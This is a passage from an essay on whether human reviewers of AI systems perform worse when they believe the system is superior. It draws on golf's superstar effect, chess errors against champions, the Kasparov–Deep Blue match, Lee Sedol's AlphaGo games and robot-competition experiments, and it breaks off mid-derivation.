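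The best pooled evidence concerns self-doubt. *The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes* (2025), a meta-analysis of 62 studies with 7,418 participants, compares people who felt able to meet the demands of a task with people who felt unable to, on tasks from mathematics to darts. Those who felt able did better, but the correlation was only 0.18 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which is about 3 percent of the variation in performance. Most of the studies were correlational, so some people may have doubted themselves because they were less skilled.

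### When should an overseer choke?

High stakes should hurt an overseer's judgment most when she has to keep many things in her head at once, as when she traces a dose through several calculations or looks for the weak step in a long argument. They should do much less harm when she only has to recognise a familiar mistake, such as a prescription for two drugs she knows never to combine. Laying the figures side by side on paper should also reduce the harm, because she then has less to remember.

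Observation alone should do little harm to this kind of step-by-step checking. In DeCaro and colleagues' experiment, being filmed barely changed how fast people learned categories with an easily stated rule. In a workplace, though, the person watching often decides promotions too. A reviewer whose supervisor judges her by comparing her verdicts with the system's is under outcome pressure as well as observation.

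Self-doubt is the condition that a seemingly superhuman system is most likely to create. It should hurt a reviewer who feels responsible for catching the system's errors but fears that she can't, because the fear takes up working memory she needs for checking. If she no longer expects to contribute anything, self-doubt should not make her choke, and she is more likely to withdraw effort instead. Choking requires a person to care about doing well, which is why DeCaro and colleagues excluded participants who rated doing well as low in importance.

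Choking may therefore not increase steadily with how capable the reviewer thinks the AI is. If a missed error would have the same consequences in both cases, a system that seems a little better than the reviewer could worry her more than one that seems unbeatable. An experiment that compared only a "human-level" system with a "superhuman" one could miss a peak in choking between the two, so a proper test would need several levels of claimed capability in between.

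## Do people play worse against a far stronger human opponent?

The chess matches that González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta studied were mostly between near equals, and the results showed only who won. Other economists have asked whether people perform below their usual level when one competitor is far better than everyone else, which they call the superstar effect. The best-known evidence is from golf. Jennifer Brown of Northwestern University compared professionals' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who in 2007 had more than twice as many world ranking points as his closest rival, according to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009).

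### Golfers in tournaments with Tiger Woods

Brown compared each golfer's scores on a given course with and without Woods playing. Her 2011 article, which *The Superstar Effect* (2012) quotes at length, found that between 1999 and 2006 top golfers took about 0.6 more strokes in the first round when Woods was in the field. Over a whole tournament, ranked players took between 0.7 and 1.3 more, depending on their rank. That is small next to a four-round total of about 280, but fewer than two strokes usually separate first place from second. Unranked players' first-round scores did not clearly change, which suggests that organisers had not simply made the courses harder for Woods.

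Brown concluded that the other golfers were trying less hard because they expected to lose. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) reports that they had significantly fewer very good holes and significantly fewer very bad ones, whereas attempting risky shots to catch up would have produced more of both. The effect also disappeared when Woods was in a slump. This finding is the most relevant to perceived capability, because Woods was still competing but his rivals had less reason to think he would win.

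However, scores cannot show why a golfer took the extra stroke. Kellogg Insight reports that several professionals were not surprised by Brown's result, but a few of them blamed "trying too hard". That would be choking, whereas Brown's explanation is that golfers tried less hard.

Other researchers doubt that the effect exists or that it is large. Connolly and Rendleman (2008), in *Dominance, Intimidation, and ‘Choking’ on the PGA Tour*, used a different method on the scores of 253 golfers from 1998 to 2001. With Woods in the field, the others played only 0.05 strokes per round worse, compared with 0.2 in an early version of Brown's study. Golfers in the same group as Woods played 0.46 strokes per round worse. If the pressure of competing with him were responsible, his partners should have done worst in the final group on the last day, when both players had the best chance of winning. There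 they played 0.39 strokes worse than normal, a difference that could be chance because there were only 31 cases. When Woods played the last round in an earlier group, his partners did 1.12 strokes worse. Crowds and cameras also followed Woods, and they may have distracted his partners regardless of what they thought of his ability. A separate study of the 2002, 2005 and 2006 seasons, which Connolly and Rendleman discuss, found no sign that golfers played worse alongside him.

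Connolly and Rendleman challenged Brown's result in 2014. *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) summarises and tests their objections. One is that the result weakens when the sample includes tournaments that Brown left out. Another is that Brown's margin of error allowed for links between one player's scores over a season, but not between different players' scores in the same tournament. Golfers in the same tournament share the same weather, grass and hole positions, so a hundred high scores from one difficult week may be little more informative than a single score.

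With the extra tournaments included, Babington and colleagues found that top-20 players did about 1.1 strokes worse over a whole event when Woods took part. Once they allowed for shared conditions, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from one stroke better to three strokes worse. Their data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with Brown's estimate of 1.4 strokes for these players. They also studied rivals of the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn, three stars at least as dominant as Woods, and found no reliable effect on top-ranked competitors in any of these settings. The lowest-ranked male skiers were about 8 percentage points more likely to complete a downhill race when Maier took part.

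### Grading every move against a champion

Chess players have to respond to a superstar's moves, whereas golfers and skiers compete against a field. In *The Queen's Gambit*, Bilen and Matros (2023) analysed about 25,000 elite tournament games from 1962 to 2019, with more than 2 million moves, to test whether players made more mistakes against five champions than in their other games. The five, who each dominated their era, were Bobby Fischer, Anatoly Karpov, Garry Kasparov, Magnus Carlsen and the women's champion Hou Yifan.

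They measured mistakes by average centipawn loss, where a lower number means better play. For each move, a chess engine calculates how much worse the resulting position is than the one its own preferred move would have produced, in hundredths of a pawn. A player who finds the engine's best move loses nothing, and one who gives away half a pawn's worth of advantage loses 50. The player's score for the game is the average over all their moves. The sample average was about 25.

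This score partly depends on how hard the game was. In 2019 Vincent Keymer, rated 2516, played Carlsen, rated 2845. After 30 moves Keymer was ahead by roughly the value of a knight or bishop, according to the engine, but he lost. The positions in that game were among the hardest tenth in the sample, so his average loss of 35, well above the norm, may not have come only from a collapse in his play.

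To take this into account, Bilen and Matros trained a neural network on another 25,000 games by players of about master strength to estimate, from the position alone, how likely a person is to make an error and how large the error will be. For the Keymer game, it predicted an average loss of 34.9, almost exactly his actual average. Late in the game, in a position he could still have drawn, he made a move that lost 180 centipawns. The network estimated a 52 percent chance of an error there, about twice the average.

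Bilen and Matros also used player fixed effects, which compare each player's games with that same player's other games. After these adjustments, average centipawn loss was 2.9 higher against a champion, or about 11 percent of the sample average. Players also made about one extra blunder in every eight games, where a blunder is a move that loses more than 300 centipawns. The rise in centipawn loss was 1.9 against Carlsen, 2.7 against Kasparov, 3.0 against Karpov, 4.4 against Fischer and 4.5 against Hou.

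The chance of losing rose by 18 percentage points, but that is weak evidence of a psychological effect. To count as a superstar, a player had to be world champion and to have won at least half of the tournaments they entered, so their opponents were bound to lose more often. Players' errors are more useful evidence, provided that they come from the player's state of mind and not from the problems the champion set.

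### Fear of the champion, or harder problems?

Bilen and Matros attribute the extra errors to choking and intimidation. They illustrate this with a story that Kasparov retells in his history of the world champions, about a 1974 game between Karpov and Lev Polugayevsky. Mikhail Tal, another former champion, walked into the hall and saw Karpov strolling calmly across the stage while Polugayevsky sat with his head in his hands. Tal assumed that Polugayevsky was in trouble, but then looked at the board and saw that he was clearly ahead. Tal wondered whether Karpov's composure had made his opponent too nervous.

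The statistics cannot show how often this happens. Nobody assigned players to face a champion at random and, more importantly, a champion differs from other opponents in skill as well as reputation. The researchers adjusted for how accurately the opponent played, so in effect they compared games in which the opponent made errors of similar size. This helps, but one move can be much harder to answer than another equally accurate one, for example if it leaves only a single saving reply that is hard to find.

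The network should capture some of that difference, but its input includes only where the pieces are and whose turn it is. Without clock data, it can't account for a player having ten seconds left because the champion has been setting him problems for three hours. It also underestimates the worst games. Its highest prediction for any game was an average loss of about 50, and roughly 8 percent of actual scores were higher. A losing player may also sensibly choose a tricky move that the engine rates as inferior, hoping his opponent will go wrong, and that move counts as an error even if it was his best chance.

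The list of adjustments for these head-to-head games also leaves out the opponent's rating. If players make slightly more errors as the opponent's strength increases, they would make the most errors against champions even without any special fear of them. A better test would compare errors against champions with errors against opponents rated just below them, to see whether errors jump or continue to rise gradually.

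The 2.9 centipawns therefore measure how much worse players do against a champion. Their belief that they are facing a champion could account for all of that difference or almost none. Only the part due to belief should carry over to an overseer, because the system she reviews usually isn't her opponent.

### A model that assumes most of the collapse

Bilen and Matros also offer a mathematical model, in which a stronger opponent makes the weaker player try less. Each player chooses an amount of effort: e₁ for the weaker player and e₂ for the champion. The champion's ability is θ (theta), and the weaker player's is 1. Suppose both play for a prize worth 1. The weaker player's expected gain is

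e₁ / (e₁ + θe₂) − θe₁

The fraction is his chance of winning, which falls as the champion's ability rises. Bilen and Matros call this effect intimidation. The second term is the amount subtracted for his effort. It also contains θ, so the same effort subtracts more against a stronger opponent, an effect they call choking. The champion's expected gain is θe₂ / (e₁ + θe₂) − e₂, where the amount subtracted for effort does not depend on θ.

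In equilibrium neither player can gain by changing effort. Setting the derivative of each player's gain to zero gives

e₂ = (e₁ + θe₂)² for the weaker player

θe₁ = (e₁ + θe₂)² for the champion

The right-hand sides are the same, so e₂ = θe₁. Substituting this into the first equation gives

e₁ = θ / (1 + θ²)²

The weaker player's effort is 0.25 when the players are equally able (θ = 1) and 0.08 when the champion is twice as able. The weaker player's chance of winning drops from one in two to one in five.

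Without the assumed choking cost, effort costs both players the same, and each exerts effort of θ / (1 + θ)². With θ at 2, this is 2/9, or about 0.22, and the weaker player wins one time in three. Facing a champion who is twice as good therefore reduces the weaker player's effort only from 0.25 to 0.22. The rest of the fall to 0.08, about five-sixths of the total, comes from the assumption that effort costs more against a champion, so the model cannot explain the collapse.

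The labels are also misleading. θ would appear in the chance of winning even if the champion were just better and frightened nobody, so the model cannot separate intimidation from skill. The effect labeled choking is closer to effort withdrawal, since it works by making people try less.

In the model, if the weaker player's prize is ten times the champion's, his effort at first rises with the champion's ability and starts to fall only when θ passes about 1.8. Chess ratings work a little like this, since beating a stronger player earns more points. An overseer who gets real credit for finding an error in a very good system might keep looking longer, even though she seldom finds one.

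### Games in which the champion did not play

Bilen and Matros also compared games between the other players in a champion's tournament with games in events without a champion. Two grandmasters playing each other in an event with Carlsen know that he is there and will probably win, but his moves can't make their game harder. This comparison therefore avoids the main difficulty with the head-to-head results.

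The table shows the change for the strongest players in each event, usually the top quarter by rating. A negative number in the last column means they played more accurately when the champion was present.

| Champion | Share of tournaments won | Extra centipawn loss when facing the champion | Change in top players' centipawn loss in games against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen, 2013–2019 | 60% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
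| Kasparov, 1995–2001 | 77% | 2.7 | −1.8 |
| Karpov, 1976–1983 | 81% | 3.0 | −1.7 |
| Fischer, 1962–1970 | 81% | 4.4 | +1.5 |
| Hou, 2014–2019 | 100% | 4.5 | +5.2 |

Other top players played better when Kasparov or Karpov was in the tournament and worse when Fischer or Hou was. The effect measured for Carlsen could easily be chance. Bilen and Matros conclude that the direction of the effect depends on how much stronger the star is than the other players. If the gap is small, the others think they can win and play better, but if it is large, they choke.

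That is plausible, but the evidence covers only five champions. Bilen and Matros rank them by how badly opponents did against them, not by an independent measure of the gap. Carlsen, Kasparov, Karpov and Hou had similar rating leads, each about 100 points above the average of the top ten in their field. Fischer's era had no official ratings. Karpov and Fischer won the same share of their tournaments, yet their presence was associated with opposite changes in opponents' performance. Hou's figure, the largest in the table, comes from only four events with her and six without. Some events without the champion were also of a different kind, such as national championships or contests to choose the champion's next challenger. Across all the champions and all the other players, the average change was close to zero.

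If the pattern is real, a system that seems slightly better than its reviewers might sharpen their judgment, while a successor that seems far better might impair it. A hospital that tested its reviewers with the first system would then get reassuring results that no longer held after the upgrade.

### When the opponent is equally strong

To isolate the effect of players' beliefs about an opponent, researchers need opponents who are equally strong but regarded differently. Chess games between women and men come close to this, because ratings measure a player's strength and a widespread stereotype holds that men are better at chess. If women make more errors against men than against equally rated women, the opponent's strength does not obviously explain the difference.

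*Gender, competition, and performance* (Backus, Cubel and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 79,000 chess games by 14,056 players from 154 national federations, according to *Study examines impact of stereotyping on performance in chess* (2022). Expert women made 11 percent more errors against men than against women, while men played equally well against both. The researchers adjusted for age and rating and compared games by the same player. The increase is proportionally about as large as the one Bilen and Matros found against champions, although the two studies measured errors differently. This makes it more believable that a player's state of mind could increase errors that much without any difference in skill.

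The finding is disputed. Tom Stafford reached the opposite conclusion in 2018, reporting that female players outperform expectations when playing men. Bilen and Matros summarise his paper as finding that women perform better against men with similar ratings. David Smerdon and colleagues replied in 2020 that women make more mistakes against men of similar strength, and interpreted this as stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse when they fear confirming a bad stereotype about their group.

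Ratings are a weak point in any such comparison because they lag behind results. A fast-improving young player is stronger than her rating and will beat expectations against both women and men. If such players meet men more often than other women do, women as a group will seem to do especially well against men. Backus and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each woman with herself and adjusting for age. They also assessed the quality of moves as well as results. On balance, this favours the view that women make more errors against men.

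Even so, the cause may not be a belief about the opponent's strength. Men played on about 8 percent longer against women before resigning, so women faced different behaviour as well as a different opponent. The study also doesn't show what the women believed. Backus and colleagues suggest that stereotypes could affect performance through effort or confidence, so the women may have tried less hard or doubted themselves.

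Tournament players can normally look up an opponent's rating. If a woman still plays worse against a man whose rating equals hers, access to his accurate rating has not been enough to prevent the effect. This is a reason to doubt that a hospital could always prevent exaggerated beliefs about an AI system by giving reviewers its true error rate. But the comparison is limited, because a stereotype about women in chess concerns the player's own group and how others will see her if she loses. An overseer who keeps hearing that people can no longer keep up with AI may feel something similar, though no one in these studies was judging a machine.

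## How did chess champions react to the first engines that could beat them?

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played six games in New York against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He had beaten an earlier version by four points to two in 1996, and according to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, most experts expected him to score at least four points again. He could not look up the new machine's strength, and outsiders knew little about it except that IBM had rebuilt its chess chip and hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to improve its chess knowledge. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½.

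| Game | Kasparov's colour | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 May | White | Kasparov won | Deep Blue made an inexplicable move in a lost position |
| 2, 4 May | Black | Deep Blue won | Kasparov resigned in a position he could probably have drawn |
| 3, 6 May | White | Draw | Kasparov built up a strong position but could not win it |
| 4, 7 May | Black | Draw | Kasparov missed at least one win |
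| 5, 10 May | White | Draw | Deep Blue escaped with a surprising counterattack |
| 6, 11 May | Black | Deep Blue won | Kasparov allowed a strong sacrifice on move 8 and resigned on move 19 |

Some commentators immediately blamed Kasparov's state of mind. The Spectator (1997) wrote that he had beaten himself by "allowing himself to be psychologically awed by the machine's calculating ability". That explanation fits his resignation in game 2 quite well, but the rest of the match less well.

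### The odd move in game 1

By the end of game 1, Kasparov had two pawns close to promotion and was winning. On move 44, Deep Blue, playing Black, moved a rook to d1 (44...Rd1). The move did nothing to stop the pawns, and IBM's team resigned after Kasparov's reply. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, explained the move in Foo's (2014) radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second a bug made it play a random one.

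The statistician Nate Silver made the story famous in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. According to *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017), Silver argued that Kasparov didn't suspect a bug and instead concluded that Deep Blue had foreseen a checkmate 20 or more moves away and was trying to delay it. This impression supposedly affected his play for the rest of the match.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the designers, told part of this story before Silver did, in *Behind Deep Blue* (2002). According to a Slashdot review of the book, Kasparov's team spent the whole night studying the move and decided that the machine had avoided the natural alternative because it had seen a very deep mate. But Hsu was on the opposing side, and the team's conclusion may not be what Kasparov believed at the board the next day.

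Campbell told Foo his theory was that Kasparov had overestimated Deep Blue, but added, "I think we'll never know unless Kasparov says himself". Others have been less cautious. The most quoted line is that Kasparov took the move for a sign of "superior intelligence". Finley attributes it to Campbell, while Boyd, of the University of Houston, attributes it to Silver. Kasparov's own website repeats the story on a page called *Man vs Machine*, but that text still contains a "citation needed" tag and looks copied from Wikipedia.

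Kasparov denies it. Mig Greengard, his longtime aide, told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. In *Deep Thinking*, his 2017 book with Greengard, Kasparov says he dismissed the move as the kind of thing computers do when they are losing.

Nobody can confirm that the bug influenced Kasparov, and the evidence suggests it probably did not. He might deny an influence out of pride, or might not have noticed it, but his behaviour supports his denial. In game 2 he set traps that made sense only against an ordinary chess program. In a passage from *Deep Thinking*, which Leto copied into the chess forum thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, he recalls wondering as he resigned that game how "the time-wasting computer from game one" could have played so well. If he remembers this correctly, he was not in awe of the computer after game 1.

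### Why Kasparov resigned game 2

In game 2, Kasparov planned to keep the position blocked, because computers of the time played badly when there was little to calculate. He also left some pawns for Deep Blue to take. If its queen had gone after them on move 36, Kasparov would have had chances to counterattack. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then played 37.Be4, a quiet bishop move that removed those chances. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov was shaken at this point because he no longer knew whether the machine still played like a computer or made mistakes at all.

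Schaeffer and Plaat explain the bishop move as a normal result of Deep Blue's search. Deep Blue first preferred the queen move, but that move began to look worse as it searched deeper, so it took about 15 minutes instead of its usual three and found a better plan. In *A new era*, written with Shamkovich, Michael Khodarkovsky, a member of Kasparov's team, places the 15-minute pause slightly earlier, at move 35. He lists it among the inconsistencies that made the team suspicious of what IBM was doing.

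The move was less extraordinary than it seemed. In *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015), the chess journalist Albert Silver checked the position with three leading engines, and all of them chose the same pawn exchange on move 36. Their analysis also showed that the queen move would have been strong if White had followed it with the bishop move. Kasparov reports that the engine on his laptop now picks 37.Be4 in under ten seconds but rates it nearly equal to the queen move he had expected.

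Deep Blue was winning by move 44, but it then moved its king to the wrong square. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints notes from 1997 in which the grandmaster John Nunn marks 44.Kf1 as a mistake and gives 44.Kh1 as the winning move. Kasparov replied 44...Rb8 and resigned after Deep Blue attacked his queen with 45.Ra6.

He could have played 45...Qe3, which takes the queen deep into White's position but gives up a bishop. After 46.Qxd6 Re8, Black threatens either to win back a bishop or to give perpetual check, a series of checks that White cannot escape and that ends in a draw once the same position has occurred three times. The defence takes precision. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, reported that one computer's analysis had White escaping with 47.h4, until further analysis found the reply 47...h5. IBM's C.J. Tan then announced on stage that the team had given 45...Qe3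 to Deep Blue, which evaluated it as a draw after several minutes.

Later engines found a better try for White, 47.Qd7+, which avoids the simplest repetitions. An analysis with the engine Rybka suggested that White's attack would continue. In 2017, MikeGL and others in the same forum thread as Leto tested the line with Stockfish 8, a far stronger engine, which scored the position as exactly level. They found no clear win for White, although one participant insisted there was one. The position was therefore very probably a draw, but Black would have had to defend for a long time.

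Kasparov considered giving up the bishop in return for checks, but in the passages that Leto copied, he says it "looked hopeless". He reasoned that computers are at their best in long sequences of checks, so Deep Blue would not have exposed its king if the checks worked. This is deference, because he judged the line by the machine's ability instead of calculating it. He also seems to have panicked. After nearly four hours of suffering, a "fatalistic depression" had set in, and he wanted to get away from the board. Even if 45...Qe3 had failed, he would have lost little more than time and energy by playing it.

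His reasoning was understandable, since Deep Blue could calculate much further than he could and checks are the easiest moves for a computer to follow. But Schaeffer and Plaat say that this draw lay just a few moves beyond the depth Deep Blue had searched. For Greengard, the puzzle was how something could "play like God, then play like an idiot" in one game. A reviewer could make the same mistake with an AI system that does one step of a task brilliantly and the next one badly.

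Kasparov writes of the resignation, "I would never have given up so pathetically against any human player". This is the best evidence that his belief about the machine mattered, because he compares what he did with what he would have done in the same position against a human. But the game against a human is imagined, he was writing 20 years later, and he has an obvious wish to explain a humiliating mistake. Missing the draw is weak evidence by itself, because a tired champion could overlook a line this deep against anyone.

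### The opening of game 6

The match was level before the last game. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann, an opening he rarely played, and on move 7 attacked a white knight with 7...h6. Deep Blue immediately gave up the knight for a pawn with 8.Nxe6, which left Kasparov's king stuck in the centre. He resigned in less than an hour.

Schaeffer and Plaat think Kasparov mixed up the order of two moves and should have played 7...Bd6 first. They cite his look of horror when he realised what he had done. The Independent wrote at the time that he simply forgot. However, Cape Argus (2024), drawing on Hsu's book, says he had prepared 7...h6.

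Kasparov later gave a similar explanation, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. He knew the sacrifice was strong but expected the machine to retreat, because computers did not give up a piece for a pawn unless they could calculate a concrete gain. To his "horror", Deep Blue took the pawn at once, and he concluded that IBM's team had already put the move into its library of openings. The look on his face would therefore fit either story. The gamble was not absurd, since other programs of the day, including the 1996 Deep Blue, could well have lost with White after the sacrifice, according to the Slashdot review.

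If Kasparov's version is correct, he lost game 2 because he overestimated Deep Blue and game 6 because he underestimated it. He gave up on the checks in game 2 because he thought the machine could not miss them, and a week later he allowed a sacrifice because he thought it would not play it. He had a poor idea of what this particular machine could and couldn't do. General awe of it would not explain both decisions.

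### Other reasons why Kasparov lost

Deep Blue had improved a lot since 1996, but it was not far superior to Kasparov. Campbell told Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that even going into the last game, he thought the match would most likely be drawn. Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to use his opportunities. He resigned game 2 when he could have drawn it, and a draw there would have made the match 3–3 if the other results had stayed the same. Deep Blue's strength explains why the match was close, but not why Kasparov resigned that game.

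He also played in a style that didn't suit him. The usual advice was to avoid early fights and wait for a computer to make positional mistakes, but Kasparov admitted in *Time* magazine later that month that this had worked only in game 1. In game 2 it led to the kind of passive position he says he despised. Schaeffer and Plaat note that both his losses came in openings favoured by his old rival Anatoly Karpov, which Kasparov knew mainly from playing against them. Playing this way could have lost him points even if he had felt calm, and it is probably the best explanation for how he got into trouble in game 2.

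Suspicion took up some of Kasparov's attention. Khodarkovsky recalls that Kasparov found it hard to prepare for game 3 because he doubted that Deep Blue was choosing all its own moves. After the game, Kasparov suggested in public that people might have been choosing some of them, which made Campbell furious. Suspecting human help means doubting that the machine is as good as it looks, which is nearly the opposite of awe. The suspicion could still have harmed his play by distracting him, and distraction is one of the two main explanations for choking.

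IBM's secrecy contributed to both the suspicion and the misjudgments. Kasparov had seen none of the new machine's games before the match. In *Deep Thinking* he calls hiding them "the strongest move of the match" and says that seeing even one earlier game with a move like 37.Be4 would have completely changed his reactions. He writes that the result might also have been different, "but I'm not sure".

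The two sides still disagree about the records. Kasparov complained in *Time* that he had not received the complete printouts of the computer's calculations. Joel Benjamin, the IBM grandmaster, replied in reader comments posted under his name on Albert Silver's article that Kasparov had seen the logs right after the match. He wrote that the logs showed every move had been the machine's first choice just before it played. IBM had adjusted the program between games, which the rules allowed. Benjamin added that he was still waiting for an apology. Two years later Kasparov apologized to the team, writing that he had been wrong about the moves that destroyed his composure. According to The Wall Street Journal (2017), he also came to doubt his suspicion that IBM had spied on his team.

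Fatigue is a weak explanation for game 2, which Kasparov played the day after a confident win, but a better one for later games. He blamed tiredness for drawing game 4, and he had no rest day between games 5 and 6. Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as dejected after game 4 and say his play in game 5 lacked energy, even after two days off.

In *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov* (*The Christian Science Monitor*, 1997), John Arquilla argued that Kasparov lost because he wrongly believed he could not win, citing his resignation in game 2 and the wins he missed in the middle games of the match. Yet by Arquilla's own account, Kasparov outplayed the machine in games 3, 4 and 5, which would be odd if he had given up. Kasparov's own explanation in *Time* was that game 2 "left a scar in my memory" and kept him from concentrating fully. In *Deep Thinking*, he also blames shame and frustration at having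 resigned too early. By that account, overestimating Deep Blue directly caused one bad decision, and regret about that decision hurt his later play.

### Kramnik and Lee Sedol

A champion can blunder against a machine without being in awe of it. In November 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, played the commercial program Deep Fritz in Bonn. In the second game he moved his queen to e3, overlooking that Deep Fritz could checkmate him on the next move. He told reporters afterwards that he had felt well, had not been tired and had rechecked the line many times. He thought he had the better position and was trying to win, so he had neither given up nor trusted the program to be right.

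Unlike Kasparov, Kramnik had received a copy of the program to study before the match, so secrecy is an unlikely cause of his blunder. The mating pattern was also rare, with a knight on an unusual square protecting White's queen, which may be why he missed it. Pressure might still have played a part, but nothing in the game shows that it did. If Kasparov had made the same blunder in 1997, people would probably now cite it as proof that Deep Blue had broken him mentally.

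The South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol seems to have done the opposite of what the awe story predicts. In March 2016 he expected to beat Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo easily, but he lost the first three games of their five-game match, and with them the match. By then he had every reason to believe the program was stronger. In the fourth game he played an unexpected move in the middle of AlphaGo's territory, known as move 78 (counting both players' moves). The program answered badly and lost. DeepMind said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000.

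Professionals later found a reply that would have defeated the move. Someone who assumed that AlphaGo would find that reply might never have played the move, just as Kasparov never tried 45...Qe3. Lee, however, said it was the only move he could see and did not describe it as a clever bet on the program's weakness.

Lee Sedol may also have felt less pressure because the match was already decided, or he may have learned from three defeats how AlphaGo played. We can't tell from one win which explanation is right, and he lost the fifth game. The win does show that a player can know a machine is stronger and still look for its mistakes.

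Lee's later career fits the idea of effort withdrawal better. When he retired in 2019, he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player again, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He could keep fighting in a single game against AlphaGo and still lose his reason to compete over the following years. A reviewer who stays alert in a short trial could also lose interest after months of finding almost nothing.

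### After years of living with stronger machines

Go professionals as a group did not get worse after programs overtook them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The comparisons required 58 billion simulated game patterns.

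Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier novelties. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged professionals to leave traditional strategies and explore.

This is good evidence that knowing about a superior machine doesn't have to worsen people's judgment. But the professionals were playing one another, usually after studying with the programs at home, and nobody asked them to find a program's errors. Part of the improvement could come from memorising the programs' recommended moves, which would raise a player's score on this measure without making her better at finding the program's errors. The study compares periods, so it can't completely separate the programs' influence from other changes in professional Go.

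In freestyle chess, players may consult computers during the game. This is closer to a reviewer's job because they must decide what to do with an engine's suggestion. Collins recounts that two amateurs with three computers won one such event, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer* quotes Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs were skilled at coaching their machines to look deeply into positions. Knowing how to question an engine apparently mattered more than being better at chess. Kasparov expects this advantage to disappear as engines improve, until the human partner adds nothing.

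In *Deep Thinking*, Garry Kasparov warns that overreliance on a machine can weaken a player's comprehension "if you take it at its word all the time". He has noticed that young players who grew up with engines can't always explain their moves. Such a player can still win at chess by remembering what the engine chose, but an overseer with the same habit would be of little use, because she is there for the cases where the system is wrong.

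### From a chess match to a review

In Game 2, Kasparov resigned a drawn position because he trusted the machine not to have made a simple mistake. He was the best player in the world, and computers did not usually intimidate him, so expertise alone will not always protect a reviewer from this error. But one resignation does not show how often this happens. Kasparov said he had never resigned a drawn position before, and people remember the match partly because this was so unusual. Games in which a champion calmly kept looking for the machine's error attract less attention, unless the champion wins, as Lee did.

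An overseer can also often get the time and help that Kasparov lacked. Both would have mattered in his case, since amateurs with ordinary chess programs found the saving line overnight and his team had confirmed it by morning. Arquilla proposed that future matches allow adjournments so that the human could rest and consult advisers. Chess organisers would have had to change the rules to allow this, but most hospitals could arrange a similar break and consultation for a doubtful diagnosis.

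Deep Blue missed the drawing line during the game, but it helped to find the draw once IBM's team entered 45...Qe3, which it needed only minutes to evaluate. A reviewer may likewise contribute a good deal by naming a specific objection and having a machine or another expert test it, even if she can't work out herself whether it holds. She should be wary of letting the original system settle the matter if its aims might conflict with hers, which was not a concern with Deep Blue.

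An overseer's mistakes are less likely to be noticed than a chess champion's. Thousands of people were checking the public final position within hours of Kasparov resigning too early, but after a reviewer approves a wrong diagnosis, usually nobody looks at the case again until the patient gets worse. Mistakes like Kasparov's could therefore be much more common among reviewers than the famous games suggest, or much rarer, since reviewers face less pressure. We can't tell which from the games, because Kasparov never faced the same moves while believing that a person had made them.

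## Does merely believing that the opponent is a machine lower performance?

Kasparov wrote that he would never have given up game 2 so easily against a human. Testing a claim like that would require keeping the opponent's moves the same and changing only who the player thinks is making them. Ordinary games against engines can't provide this comparison, because a player facing a strong engine also has harder problems to solve and may lose heart when losing, both of which could happen against a strong human too.

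A player may believe that her opponent isn't human, and she may also believe that it is far stronger than she is. Today the two beliefs usually go together, but Kasparov began game 2 expecting a machine with the usual weaknesses. The belief about strength matters more for an overseer, because she normally knows that she is reviewing a machine.

Contests with robots best separate the effect of belief from the effect of difficulty, because a faster robot did not make the person's own task any harder. A chess tournament with secret engine help is the next best evidence. The researchers decided who received help, but the players formed their own suspicions. In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, players faced opponents of very different strengths, so belief and difficulty changed together. The weakest evidence comes from interviews, which recorded only players' suspicions, and from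 figures on the grandmaster Hans Niemann's opponents, which cover only the quality of their moves.

### Racing a robot for money

*Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots* (Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 60 people each competed against a robot arm. The task was to count how often the letter G appeared in a string of 20 characters, then put a block into the matching bin, marked 3, 4 or 5. A correct answer earned a point, and a wrong one locked the person's submit button for ten seconds. Each person played ten rounds of up to two minutes. The researchers set the robot's speed at random for each round, so that it would finish with roughly 5 to 45 points. People scored about 20 on average.

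After the contest, a lottery decided whether the person won a prize of up to about $4. If h was the person's score and r the robot's, her chance of winning was

(h − r + 50) / 100

Each correct answer added one percentage point no matter how fast the robot was, so someone who cared only about her average winnings had no reason to slow down against a fast robot.

People worked slightly more slowly against faster robots. In *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023) calculate that each extra point the robot scored lowered the person's score by 0.043 points. People therefore gave about 1.7 fewer correct answers against the fastest robot than against the slowest, or 8 percent of a typical score. They also rated their own competence lower after rounds with a faster robot, although the strings they worked on were no harder.

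The researchers had predicted the drop in effort from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a disappointment more strongly than an equally large pleasant surprise. Suppose a person has a chance p of winning a prize v, and disappointment weighs λ (lambda) times as much as a pleasant surprise. Leaving aside the cost of effort, the contest is worth this much to her:

pv + p(1 − p)v − λp(1 − p)v

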